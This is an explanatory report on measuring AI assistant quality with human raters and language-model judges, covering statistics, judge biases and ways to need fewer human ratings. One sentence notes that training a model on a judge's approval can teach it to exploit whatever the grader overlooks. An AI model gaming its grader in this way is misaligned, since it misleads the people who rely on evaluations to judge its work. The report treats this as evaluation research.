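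All the original experiments in the 2024 and 2025 rounds date from 2018 to 2022, and the organisers expected the 2025 round to be the last. This leaves little direct evidence about how well ratings of current models repeat. Several of the old systems also differed greatly in quality, so comparisons between two good modern assistants may well repeat less often.

### How many comparisons are enough

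Some repetitions will fail even if nobody makes a mistake, because small studies leave a lot to chance. If raters prefer the new assistant in a share *p* of *n* comparisons, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a 50% win rate and 170 comparisons, the margin of error is 7.5 percentage points. A new assistant that wins 53% of 170 comparisons could therefore have a true win rate from 45.5% to 60.5%, so the bank can't conclude whether the new version is better or the two are equal.

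The bank can also work out in advance how many comparisons it needs. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. If *p* is now the true preference, and the bank uses the usual 5% threshold for a significant result, the number needed is

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

Detecting a true preference of 55% takes about 780 comparisons. The table assumes no ties and independent comparisons.

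| True preference for the better assistant | Comparisons needed for 80% power | Power with 170 comparisons | Chance that two studies of 170 name the same winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 8% | 58% |
| 55% | 780 | 26% | 83% |
| 60% | 190 | 75% | 99% |
| 65% | 85 | 98% | Over 99% |

A study of 170 comparisons is large enough to find a clear winner, but it will miss a true 55% preference about three times in four. When it does detect that preference, it will exaggerate it, because a win rate has to reach about 57.6% to count as significant. A second team that repeats the study will probably get a lower figure and may report that the finding failed to repeat.

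The bank doesn't always need a significant result. If two versions of its assistant cost the same and are equally safe, it can choose the one that is ahead. If the true preference is 55%, the version that is ahead after only 170 comparisons will be the better one about 90% of the time. The bank needs the larger study if the new version costs twice as much, or if it wants to tell customers that the new version is better. It might also decide that a five-point preference isn't worth paying for, and plan a study just large enough to detect a 60% preference.

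When three raters judge each of 170 pairs, their 510 verdicts carry less information than verdicts on 510 separate pairs, because verdicts on the same pair overlap. If the raters' chance-corrected agreement is 0.4, their verdicts are about as informative as single verdicts on 283 pairs. For measuring a win rate, the bank would therefore gain more by adding new enquiries than by having more people judge the old ones. It should still spread the enquiries over many raters, because if the same three people judge all 780 pairs, the result will be a precise measure of only those three people's preferences.

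A sample of 170 replies is also too small to rule out rare faults. If raters find no wrong deadlines in it, the true rate could still be as high as 17 in every 1,000 replies, at 95% confidence.

### Tests that serve one decision

Mei and colleagues accept that teams working on fast-changing models may reasonably put speed before thorough reporting, but they want some basic documentation whenever people do the rating. A manager at the bank might reply that an internal test needs hardly any, because it serves one decision and no outsider will repeat it.

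This is partly right, because some of the 20 details, such as the code for the rating page, are mainly useful to outsiders. If five colleagues spend ten minutes choosing between two greetings, a written record would be of little use to anyone.

However, companies often reuse a score after the decision it was meant for. Suppose the bank's raters found 93 of 100 replies fit to send in March and 88 of 100 in June. The assistant may have got worse, the June raters may have been stricter, the refund rule may have changed, or the gap may be due to chance. If the bank kept the March replies and guidelines, it can have the June raters grade both sets. If it kept only the two percentages, it can't tell these explanations apart. The bank will also need to know what the March raters were judging if it later uses their ratings to check a model judge.

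Memory is a poor substitute for a written record because staff leave. Most of the academics who couldn't help Belz and colleagues had changed jobs, and the bank's employees change jobs too.

A one-page record would cover most internal tests. It should give the exact question, the guidelines and policy the raters saw, who the raters were, how the bank chose the enquiries, and how it handled ties and excluded answers. The bank should also keep the replies and every individual verdict, because a summary score can be wrong. In the fact-checking experiment, the two labs found the problem with the published scores only because someone had saved the raw responses.

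## Language models as judges compared with human raters

A company that keeps its raters' individual verdicts can use them to test a model judge. Such judges became popular after Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers matched people's choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. Whether a model judge can replace the raters also depends on which cases it gets wrong and how good the raters' verdicts were.

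### How a model judge works

The bank can have a model judge grade a refund reply by giving it a prompt with the customer's message, the refund rule, the reply and the criteria. The prompt also tells the judge whether to answer yes or no, give a score from 1 to 5, or choose between two drafts. If the bank has a rubric, the judge can answer one item at a time and ordinary software can add up the points. If the prompt leaves out the refund rule, the judge may approve Draft A, as an uninformed rater would.

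The wording of a judge's prompt can greatly affect how well its verdicts match human ratings. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, asked a judge whether a model's reply had the same content as a reply written by a person. Yes-or-no verdicts correlated at 0.40 with human ratings, but at only 0.23 when the judge also had to explain them. On a five-point scale, asking for an explanation made almost no difference. The judge also did worse with the instructions the researchers had written for people than with prompts written for a model. A company should test the exact prompt it plans to use, because a good result with one prompt is weak evidence about another.

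When a judge chooses between two drafts, it may favour the one that comes first. Evaluators usually correct for this by asking twice, with the drafts in opposite orders. Suppose a judge would choose Draft B 60% of the time if order had no effect, and that coming first adds 15 percentage points to a draft's chances. The judge then chooses B 75% of the time when B comes first and 45% when it comes second, which averages to 60%. Many evaluators count a pair as a tie if the verdict changes with the order. A high share of such ties is a warning that the judge may be responding to order, since a judge that always chose the first draft would tie every pair.

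### Length and self-preference

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct biases that come from the text itself. Unell and colleagues list two such biases, a preference for longer answers and self-preference, in which a model rates its own outputs too highly. For length, they point to AlpacaEval, a chatbot test that statistically estimates the effect of length and removes it. As with human votes, this adjustment can also remove credit for useful detail.

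Self-preference matters when a company uses one developer's model to compare assistants from several developers. A simple check is to compare each assistant's win rate under the judge with its win rate under human raters. If raters prefer assistant X in 50% of comparisons and the judge prefers it in 58%, the judge favours X by eight percentage points relative to the raters. This bias can be hidden in an overall agreement figure, because the judge may overrate X and underrate another assistant.

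OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval may show self-preference. Patwardhan and colleagues built the grader on GPT-5 and found that it agreed less well with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models, which they relate to earlier evidence that models favor their own output. The greater difficulty of grading work by capable models can't fully explain this, because the strongest model in the study was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the grader came closest to the experts' level of agreement with one another on models from other developers.

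Lower agreement doesn't show whether the grader rated GPT-5 too high or too low. The grader may also have missed formatting errors, which were the main reason GPT-5 lost to professionals. It lacked some of the fonts in the files, so the layout it processed sometimes differed from the one experts saw. Missing formatting errors would lead it to overrate GPT-5 even if it had no bias toward its own work.

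### Published comparisons with people

Overall, OpenAI's grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, compared with 70.8% between experts. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as only 5% below the experts, but the gap in accuracy is probably wider. Leaving ties aside and assuming independent errors,

agreement = (expert accuracy × grader accuracy) + (expert error rate × grader error rate)

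If each expert is right about 82% of the time, as before, the grader is right about 74% of the time and makes nearly 50% more errors than a single expert. A majority of three experts would be right about 92% of the time, so a company that replaced such a panel with the grader would lose about 18 points of accuracy, much more than five.

The 65.7% also covers only tasks the grader could handle, since the researchers left out 12 of the 220, for instance because grading them required internet access or a programming language other than Python. They offer the grader as a cheaper aid and still recommend grading by experts.

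Subasic and colleagues at the freelance marketplace Upwork studied conversations closer to customer support. Professional writers wrote dialogues on topics such as cancelling a subscription or planning a trip. At each point in a dialogue, a model wrote the next turn, and five people compared it with the writer's version. They scored how similar the two were in content and style, and whether the model's turn was reasonable. The full collection has 30,715 sets of five ratings.

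The raters' agreement was modest, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.33, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The table shows how well two kinds of judge matched the raters' most common score.

| Raters who gave the most common score | Judge using a five-point scale | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

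The model judges did best on items where the human raters agreed. This is partly unavoidable, because a score that only two of five raters chose is an unreliable standard. But unanimous items are also likely to be easy. Raters agreed most about turns that the researchers had picked at random or made by rewording the writer's own text. A company that tests its judge only on items with unanimous ratings will therefore overestimate how well it performs.

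Disagreement among raters can't explain the five-point judge's 0.63 on unanimous items. Some of the mismatches may have been near misses, such as a 4 where all five people gave a 5, but a company that sends only replies scoring 5 would still hold that reply back if it relied on the judge.

Simpler metrics did as well as the judges or better in this study. For content, the judges' correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.23 to 0.40, compared with 0.34 for ROUGE-1, 0.40 for BERTScore and 0.58 for a metric that compares vectors representing each whole message. The study used different kinds of correlation for scores and for yes-or-no verdicts, so small differences mean little. The task also suited these metrics, because people were rating similarity to a known text. In one example, a customer asks how to make a printer the default, and the model gives much the same directions as the writer,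 plus some extra steps. A rater accepts the reply as reasonable but gives it 3 out of 5 for content and the lowest score for style. The study is therefore better evidence about judging resemblance than about judging whether a reply is good.

Model judges have done better on narrower questions. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues had ten models hold 48,540 simulated conversations and used a model judge to decide whether each model showed a particular behaviour, such as helping a student reason instead of doing the work. When experts reviewed some of the verdicts, their majority view matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases (kappa = 0.667).

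These two figures imply that chance agreement was about 50%. A judge could not have reached 83.3% just by giving the most common answer, so that figure is more informative than the 94.4% agreement on freelance projects, nearly all of which failed. The judge and the experts still differ on one verdict in six. If the judge makes mistakes at that rate in both directions for every model, a true gap of 30 points between two models will appear as 20, but the better model will stay ahead. The ranking can change if the judge makes more mistakes about one developer's models.

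Results also depend heavily on the task, as Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues found in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), which compared model judges with people on 20 evaluation tasks. Subasic and colleagues cite that study as evidence that model judges often do no better than non-expert raters. The research organisation RAND similarly found that its best rubric-based grader matched, and sometimes outperformed, a small pilot group of non-experts. Matching a non-expert isn't enough for a contract summary, where the company would otherwise ask a lawyer.

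Automatic scores have come closest to human ones in machine translation. Proietti and colleagues (2025) ranked human raters alongside automatic metrics by how well each matched a separate set of human ratings. The best metrics often ranked level with the human raters or above them. These were modern metrics, many trained on earlier human ratings, rather than word-overlap metrics like BLEU.

A metric can outrank a human rater in such a test because people sometimes tire or skip sentences, but also because the metric has learned habits that raters share, including bad ones. Proietti and colleagues advise caution about claiming that metrics now match human raters. Translation raters can also check their judgments against a source text, which a company doesn't have when judging whether a reply is tactful.

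### From agreement to replacement

A judge model's ratings can match employees' ratings as often as employees' ratings match each other, even when the model is unfit for the job. If the bank finds this level of agreement, it might conclude that the model can take over, and for many routine replies that may work well.

A language model judge can agree with employees because they share a bias. Suppose they compare 100 pairs of drafts, and the more fluent draft is accurate in 80 pairs and false in the other 20. The judge and each employee independently choose the more fluent draft 90% of the time, whether or not it is accurate. The judge then agrees with any employee on 82% of pairs, as often as two employees agree with each other. But each of them chooses the accurate draft in only 10% of the 20 pairs where the more fluent one is false.

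The bank loses nothing in a single round of grading if it replaces biased employees with an equally biased judge. But an employee may eventually learn from a customer's complaint that fluent replies can be false, while the judge will keep making the same mistake until someone changes its prompt or the model. The bank might also train its assistant on the judge's verdicts, and training on approval can teach a model to exploit whatever the grader overlooks, as Wen and colleagues found with human raters.

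An average can also hide a small group of serious errors. Suppose 30 of 1,000 customers report a stolen card, and the assistant tells them to wait for a refund when they should block the card at once. Every employee rejects these replies, but the judge approves them all.

| | Replies | Two employees agree | Judge and employee agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary enquiries | 970 | 90% | 93% |
| Stolen cards | 30 | 100% | 0% |
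| All enquiries | 1,000 | 90.3% | 90.2% |

The overall figures are almost identical because the judge is slightly more consistent than an employee on ordinary enquiries. The bank would find the problem by reporting agreement separately for each type of enquiry, or by having someone read the replies that the judge approved but an employee rejected. It should also count wrongly approving a reply about a stolen card as a far worse error than wrongly rejecting a greeting.

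A judge's agreement with human raters also depends on which raters the bank asks. In Narayanan's study of news summaries, the judge might have passed a test against the experts' ratings but would have failed one against the crowdworkers' ratings.

### The alternative annotator test

Comparing two percentages leaves open how close is close enough, and whether the gap is due to chance. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical test for this. At least three people and the judge grade the same sample of outputs, and the test then runs as follows:

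1. Set one person aside, say Anna, and use the other people's verdicts as the reference.
2. For each output, check whether Anna or the judge is closer to the others. The closer one gets a point, and both get a point if they are equally close.
3. Compare their shares of points. The judge may fall short of Anna by a fixed allowance, which the company sets in advance because the judge is cheaper and faster. A significance test checks that the shortfall is smaller than the allowance.
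4. Repeat this with each of the other people set aside in turn, with a correction for running several tests.
5. The judge passes overall if it passes against at least half of the people.

The size of the allowance can decide whether the judge passes. Suppose Anna and the judge are equally close to the others on 80 of 100 replies, Anna is closer on 12 and the judge is closer on 8. Anna then has 92 points and the judge 88. The judge fails with an allowance of 10 points, because a true shortfall of 10 would produce a gap this small nearly one time in eleven. It passes with an allowance of 15. The bank should therefore choose the allowance before it sees the data, and be able to justify accepting that much less agreement.

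In the test, which covered ten datasets and six models, models could sometimes replace human raters. Commercial models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones, and the prompt again affected the results. Those models are now old, so the method will stay useful longer than the results.

The original test requires every rater to grade the same items, which is awkward for companies because most send each reply to whoever is free. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a new sample from the graded items, picks a few human ratings for each item, and replaces one of them with the judge's. It then compares agreement within these mixed panels with agreement within the all-human panels. The judge passes if the data are strong enough to rule out a drop in agreement larger than a set margin. About 100 items are often enough. Models passed in about half of the real cases tested,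 and the result depended mainly on the task.

Passing either test is a reason to let the judge replace one person in that group, for that kind of output and with that prompt. It doesn't show that the judge's verdicts are correct. In the fluent-drafts example, the judge would pass easily because it makes the same mistakes as everyone else. A judge could also pass while approving every reply about stolen cards, if there were few enough of them. Passing doesn't justify replacing the whole panel either, because the other people's verdicts were the reference.

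A pass means little if the human raters barely agree with each other. If the bank's raters skim the replies and click almost at random, replacing one of them with a judge that also clicks at random would hardly reduce the panel's agreement, because it was already close to chance. The bank needs to check that its raters are reliable before it tests whether the judge is as good as they are.

### When weak ratings make judges look alike

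Companies use model judges because good human ratings are scarce, but they need such ratings to check whether a judge works. Unell and colleagues observe that testing a judge therefore runs into the same problem of scale that the judge was supposed to solve. Testing it on cheap ratings saves money, but these can make a good judge and a poor one look much the same.

The table assumes yes-or-no verdicts and independent errors, and shows how often judges of different accuracy would agree with a single rater.

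| | Rater right 95% of the time | Rater right 80% | Rater right 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge right 98% of the time | 93% | 79% | 60% |
| Judge right 80% | 77% | 68% | 56% |
| Judge right 60% | 59% | 56% | 52% |

The best and worst judges differ by 34 points when the raters are careful, but by only eight when the raters are poor, which makes all three judges look mediocre. With a sample of 200 replies, the margin of error would be about seven points, so the bank could easily choose the wrong judge.

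A fixed standard can also lead a company to reject a good judge. Unell and colleagues describe companies that will use a judge only if its reliability, measured against human ratings, is above a set threshold. Suppose the bank requires a correlation of at least 0.75. If its human ratings have a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect judge would typically reach only about 0.71. The bank would probably reject it and might then spend months rewriting the prompt, when the problem was the ratings.

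Averaging more ratings reduces the effect of independent errors, but errors that raters share can still rank a worse judge above a better one. If the bank's raters haven't seen the refund rule, a judge that approves Draft A will agree with them more often than a judge that correctly rejects it.

The bank can avoid this circularity by using evidence that doesn't depend on the raters' opinion. For example, it can give the judge the same test of planted wrong deadlines that it gives its raters. Unell and colleagues mention a similar public test, JudgeBench, which uses questions with objectively correct answers because a preference for a certain style could mislead judges. Both tests check facts but not tone.

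For tone, the bank could have a senior employee settle the cases on which the judge and the raters disagree, without knowing which verdict came from the judge. If she sides with the judge in most of them, the low agreement was mainly due to the raters' mistakes. She should also read some cases on which they agreed, because those would contain any mistakes they share.

### Who grades GDPval-style tests now

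Models now do most of the public grading of GDPval-style work. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval called GDPval-AA. At first, a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, chose between two models' work on the same task. In June 2026, the company replaced this judge with a rotating panel of leading models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its current methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, still has a panel of judges compare pairs of outputs in version 2.1.

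A panel of judges from different developers reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. If three judges each score their own developer's models nine points too high, averaging their scores gives each of those developers a three-point advantage over a fourth with no judge on the panel. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for long reports.

The June update also shows why it would be useful to bring experts back from time to time. Artificial Analysis set human performance at 1000 on its Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The top model, Claude Fable 5, scored 1818, which, taken literally, means the judges would prefer its work to a professional's about 99% of the time. That February, GDPval's human experts had preferred the leading model at the time in 60% of comparisons and rated another 14% as ties.

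Fable 5 is a newer model, and Artificial Analysis allowed it up to 250 steps per task, so much of the difference may be real progress. Elo scores, which are extrapolated from chains of comparisons, can also exaggerate large gaps. But model judges may rate other models' work more highly than experts do, and experts would have to grade the same files to determine how much of the lead comes from that.

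The current version, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, no longer uses people as a reference point for its scores. It sets the scale by giving one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a score of 1600. A company can use the scores to see which models the judges prefer, but would need other evidence to decide whether a model's work is good enough to send to a client. The top three models are within ten points of each other, with margins of error of 25 points or more, so their order means little.

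People still help choose the graders. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis switched three of its other tests to a new grading model, which it had selected for "strong agreement with human judgment". The switch changed most models' overall scores by less than a point. Those tests consist largely of questions with known answers, where people can check a grader's verdict fairly easily, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model would judge a business report.

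In October Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA from its main index, though it still publishes the scores. The index's largest test of office work is now AA-Briefcase, which has 91 private tasks from multi-week projects. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, each piece of work is marked pass or fail on rubric items and is compared with another model's work, separately for the quality of the analysis and of the presentation. Judging presentation separately makes it easier to see when a model is winning on polish, although a neat layout could still influence how the judge rates the analysis.

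For legal work, Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three judges and a stricter rule. Work gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning an important claim that the source documents don't support, even if it passes every item on the rubric. A lawyer would probably apply the same rule to a contract summary, since one invented clause can do more harm than twenty correct ones can offset. The rule works only if the judges detect these hallucinations.

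## The cost of human evaluation and ways to need less of it

A lawyer has to read the contract to check whether a model judge has missed an invented clause. This reading is slow and expensive, and how much of it a company should pay for depends on what human ratings cost and what the company could lose without them.

### What expert grading takes

Experts made 1,980 comparisons per model for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, and Patwardhan and colleagues report that each comparison took over an hour on average. Grading one model takes roughly 2,000 expert hours, about a year's full-time work for one person. Grading all seven models in the study would take about 14,000 hours, though experts who ranked several models' work on the same task together would have saved some reading.

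The Remote Labor Index needs far less time per judgement than GDPval, even though its freelance projects took professionals 28.9 hours on average, compared with seven for a GDPval task. Mazeika and colleagues gave evaluators up to 20 minutes to decide whether a client would accept an agent's work, and they took 11.4 on average. With three evaluators for each of the 230 projects in the private test set, grading one agent takes about 131 hours. Evaluators had up to 30 minutes to compare two agents' work and took 17.4 on average, which comes to about 200 hours for each pair of agents.

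These averages come from a round in which nearly everything failed, and an evaluator can reject a corrupt file almost at once. Good work takes longer to check. If every pass-or-fail judgement took the full 20 minutes, grading one agent would take 230 hours.

Hourly rates vary even more than the number of hours. In *Metric Match*, Unell and colleagues put the cost of expert oncologists at up to $500 an hour. They cite *CancerGUIDE*, an earlier study by Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025), for which 13 oncologists spent more than 130 hours in total on the records of 121 lung cancer patients. At $500 an hour, that work would cost more than $65,000.

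But the $65,000 is the price of an answer key, not of grading a model's answers. Those oncologists traced each patient's notes through the official treatment guidelines and recorded the correct path. A company can reuse an answer key for every new model, but it can't use a rating of one model's report to grade the next model's.

Other researchers have paid doctors much less. *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019) gives average rates of $13.88 to $19.05 an hour for doctors who wrote and answered questions about trial reports. For *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (2023), three workers from the freelance site Upwork rated medical summaries for a little over $3,700 in total. Together they worked at most about 137 hours, so they earned at least $27 an hour on average.

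The table applies these rates to the two tests of professional work. It is only an illustration, because Patwardhan and colleagues say they paid their experts well but don't say how much.

| Hourly rate | GDPval, one model (2,000 hours) | Remote Labor Index, one agent (131 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| $19 | $38,000 | $2,500 |
| $27 | $54,000 | $3,500 |
| $500 | $1,000,000 | $65,500 |

### Delay and wrong decisions

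Expert grading also takes time that a company may not have. If fifty experts each give ten hours a week, 2,000 hours of grading take four weeks. Developers now release new models every few weeks, so by the time the company has a precise score for a model, it may no longer plan to use that model.

The company may also be unable to repeat the evaluation. *EuroExec* (2026), a study of how models handle executives' decisions, warns that adding newer models becomes less and less feasible as the organisation loses access to its experts. A new panel would score the work differently, so the company would have to pay that panel to grade the old model's work as well.

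The bank can set these costs against what it stands to lose. An evaluation is worth running if

chance of a bad version × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of ratings + cost of delay + cost of false alarms

Suppose one in ten new versions of the bank's assistant has a serious fault, and each fault would cost £200,000 in complaints and compensation before anyone noticed it. An evaluation that catches four out of five of these faults is worth an average of £16,000 per version. If the delay costs £4,000 and wrongly rejecting good versions costs £2,000, the bank should pay up to £10,000 for the ratings. That buys 500 hours from employees at £20 an hour, but only 25 hours from a specialist at £400 an hour.

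The result depends mostly on the size of the loss. If the bank could spot the fault and restore the old version in an afternoon, at a cost of £2,000, the same evaluation would be worth only £160. The bank would do better to have one employee read a few dozen replies before launch. For software that writes clinical notes, even a large panel of doctors may be worth paying for, because a mistake could harm a patient.

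### Correcting many automatic scores with a few ratings

The bank doesn't have to choose between a few human ratings and thousands of automatic ones. It can use the human ratings to estimate the judge's average error, and subtract that from the judge's average over everything:

corrected average = judge's average over all replies − (judge's average − raters' average, on the human-rated replies)

Survey statisticians have long used this kind of correction. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to many other statistics and showed how to calculate valid margins of error without knowing how the automatic scores are produced.

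Suppose the judge approves 87% of 10,000 replies. The bank then takes another 200 replies at random from the same stream, and both the judge and the bank's employees grade them.

| | Judge: send | Judge: reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees: send | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Employees: reject | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

On these 200 replies, the judge approves 84% and the employees approve 80%, so the judge is too generous by four points. The corrected figure for the assistant is 87 − 4 = 83%. With *n* human-rated replies and *N* others, the margin of error is

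margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors / *n* + variance of the judge's scores / *N*)

Here an "error" is the judge's verdict minus the employee's on the same reply, counting "send" as 1 and "reject" as 0. The margin is 4.8 points, compared with 5.5 if the bank had used only its 200 human ratings.

Subtracting the whole error is not the best use of the judge, because some of the four points may be chance. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, which the method calculates from the data:

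corrected average = raters' average + λ × (judge's average over all replies − judge's average on the human-rated replies)

A weight of 1 gives the plain subtraction, and a weight of 0 leaves the judge out. For the bank, the best weight is about 0.64. The estimate becomes 80 + 0.64 × 3, or about 82%, and the margin falls to 4.5 points.

With the best weight and unlimited automatic scores, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times what it would be with human ratings alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's and the raters' verdicts on single replies. In the example, ρ is 0.6, so the bank needs 36% fewer ratings for the same precision. Plain subtraction would reduce the number by only 26%.

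| ρ | Human ratings saved | Ratings needed instead of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 182 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 128 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 72 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 38 |

The saving grows slowly at first as the correlation rises. At a correlation of 0.3, about the best that any word-based metric reached on single hotel and restaurant descriptions, the saving is hardly worth the effort.

### Why the savings are often small

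Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, applied the correction to generated text five years before prediction-powered inference was named. They collected 10,000 crowdworker judgements of news summaries and answers to questions, and used metrics such as ROUGE for the automatic scores. The correction reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13%.

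Noisy ratings, like weak metrics, limit how many ratings can be saved. When people rated the overall quality of summaries, disagreement between raters contributed as much variance as real differences between the summaries did, so the ratings had a reliability of 0.5. The share of ratings saved can't exceed their reliability, so even a perfect metric could save only half of them.

Better questions can therefore save money too. Chaganty and colleagues also asked people to edit each summary until it was good, and measured how much they changed. This cut the noise from raters, relative to real differences between summaries, by almost two thirds. But editing cost about $0.40 a summary instead of $0.15, so needing fewer ratings did not necessarily lower the total cost. Asking people to highlight the passage that supported their verdict on an answer made the verdicts substantially better at no extra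 cost.

The correction would not have reduced GDPval's human rating time much either. If we ignore ties and assume that models and professionals each win about half the comparisons, the automated grader's 65.7% agreement with experts corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.31. At that level, the correction would save about 10% of the ratings, or 200 of the 2,000 hours, and somewhat more if the researchers first averaged the three experts' verdicts.

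A better judge helps, but companies often have a judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades. For that case, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, however many automatic scores there are. The proof covers yes-or-no scores and random sampling. Accuracy here means how often the judge gives the correct grade and how often the model's work deserves a pass.

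The limit is so strict because a good model makes few mistakes. Suppose 900 of 1,000 replies are good and the judge grades 900 correctly, which it could also do by approving everything. If it rejects 50 of the 100 bad replies and 50 good ones, its correlation with the truth is 0.44 and it saves 20% of the labels. If it rejects all 100 bad replies and 100 good ones, it saves 44% of the labels.

In experiments with exam questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that yes-or-no scores saved more than half the labels only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The earlier studies they reviewed rarely saved more than a third.

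The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the work. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to 75%. Judging may be that much easier for the bank's refund deadlines, because the judge only has to compare a date with a rule. This is less likely for contract summaries, where finding a missing clause takes much the same skill as including it.

The same mathematics applies to cheap human raters. The bank could have crowdworkers grade thousands of replies and use a few hundred expert ratings to correct those grades. But if the crowdworkers are no more accurate than the assistant, their grades can't reduce the number of expert ratings needed by more than half.

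High agreement between the judge and employees doesn't guarantee that the bank will need fewer human ratings. Suppose employees approve 95% of replies, and the judge approves 95% at random. They agree on 90.5% of replies and the judge's average is right, but its ratings have zero correlation with the employees' ratings. Plain subtraction would then double the variance, so the bank would need twice as many human ratings as without the judge. With *PPI++*, the weight on the judge's ratings would be close to zero, so they would have almost no effect on the estimate.

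### What the correction assumes

The human-rated replies must be a random sample of the replies the bank wants to measure. If employees grade only short replies because those take less time, the correction will reflect only the judge's errors on short replies.

An old correction may also be wrong for a new version of the assistant. In the bank's table, the judge approved 95% of the replies that employees approved and 40% of those they rejected. If employees would approve only 60% of the next version's replies, the judge would approve 73% at those rates. Subtracting the old four points gives 69%, which is still nine points too high. The judge's overestimate has grown from four points to 13 because there are more bad replies for it to approve.

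One alternative is to correct for the two approval rates separately:

share of good replies = (judge's overall rate − its rate for bad replies) / (its rate for good replies − its rate for bad replies)

This gives (0.73 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or 60%, which is right. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these two rates into a statistical model and can let them vary by type of output. But the new version may make mistakes that the judge is worse at spotting. The 40% figure also comes from only 40 rejected replies, so its margin of error is 15 points. Fresh ratings for each version are safer, although they reduce the saving.

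The bank also needs one set of ratings for improving the judge and another for measuring its error. If it rewrites the judge's prompt until the verdicts match the 200 ratings, the judge will look more accurate on those replies than it is on others. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that reusing data this way makes the margin of error too narrow.

Even when all these conditions hold, the method corrects towards the human ratings, so it inherits their bias. Suppose a tenth of the bank's replies promise refunds too early, as Draft A did. A judge that has been given the refund rule is right to reject them, and it approves 85% of all replies. Employees who haven't seen the rule also approve the false replies, so they approve 95%. Plain subtraction would then change an accurate 85% to 95%, and more ratings from the same employees would make the bank more confident in the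 wrong figure.

### Selective review

A corrected average measures the assistant's overall quality but doesn't identify the bad replies. To find them, a company can have experts review the cases where its judge has low confidence and accept the judge's verdicts on most of the others, as some teams that run agents already do. One way to measure confidence is to run the judge several times, or use several judges, and see how often the verdicts match.

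In *CancerGUIDE*, Unell, Codella and colleagues used such signals to predict whether a model's treatment recommendation was correct. Given one correct and one incorrect recommendation, their classifier would score the correct one higher about 80% of the time. That is good enough to decide what an oncologist should read first, but some wrong recommendations will still get high scores.

A company therefore needs to check a random sample of the high-confidence cases too. Suppose the bank's judge marks 1,000 of 10,000 replies as low-confidence. Employees read all 1,000 and reject 300. They also read a random 300 of the other 9,000 and reject 6, or 2%.

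| | Replies | Read by employees | Rejected | Estimated bad replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge unsure | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Judge confident | 9,000 | 300 | 6 | 180 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,300 | 306 | 480 |

The estimated share of bad replies is 4.8%. The bank would have reported 3% if it had assumed that every confident verdict was right. Pooling everything its employees read would have given 306 out of 1,300, or 24%, because they mostly read difficult cases, so the bank has to weight each group by its size.

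The sample also gives the bank only a rough estimate of how many bad replies are in the larger group. With 6 rejections in 300, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%, or roughly 65 to 390 bad replies. The replies the judge was confident about may therefore contain more bad ones than those it was less confident about.

Low confidence from the judge shouldn't be the only reason to send a reply to an expert. A judge may wrongly approve every reply about stolen cards with high confidence, and a random sample of 300 replies might include very few of them. The bank could have someone read every reply on that subject.

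Selective review can also distort comparisons between assistants. Dorner and colleagues warn that letting a judge abstain when its confidence is low adds bias if it abstains at different rates on good and bad work. If the judge tends to abstain on one assistant's mistakes, and the bank scores only the remaining verdicts, that assistant will look better than it is.

### Choosing which replies people rate

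Before relying on a judge, the bank may want to know how closely its scores follow its employees' scores. With only 20 or 30 human ratings, a random sample can give a misleading answer. *Metric Match* (June 2026) is a method for choosing a more representative set:

1. The judge and several other models score every reply.
2. The evaluator calculates how closely the judge's scores match the other models' scores over the whole collection.
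3. A program draws 20 random sets of the size that the company can afford to have people rate.
4. It keeps the set in which the judge matches the other models about as closely as it does overall.
5. People rate that set, and the evaluator calculates how closely the judge matches them.

Unell and colleagues tested this on stories, news summaries and medical texts, using each of five models as the judge and between 5 and 50 human-rated items. The average error in the estimated match was 18.7% smaller than with random choice, and the method needed 32.5% fewer ratings for the same accuracy.

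A company that uses the method once may not notice the difference, because in single trials it beat random choice only 53.8% of the time. The advantage was largest with very few ratings, and by this measure it had almost disappeared with 50.

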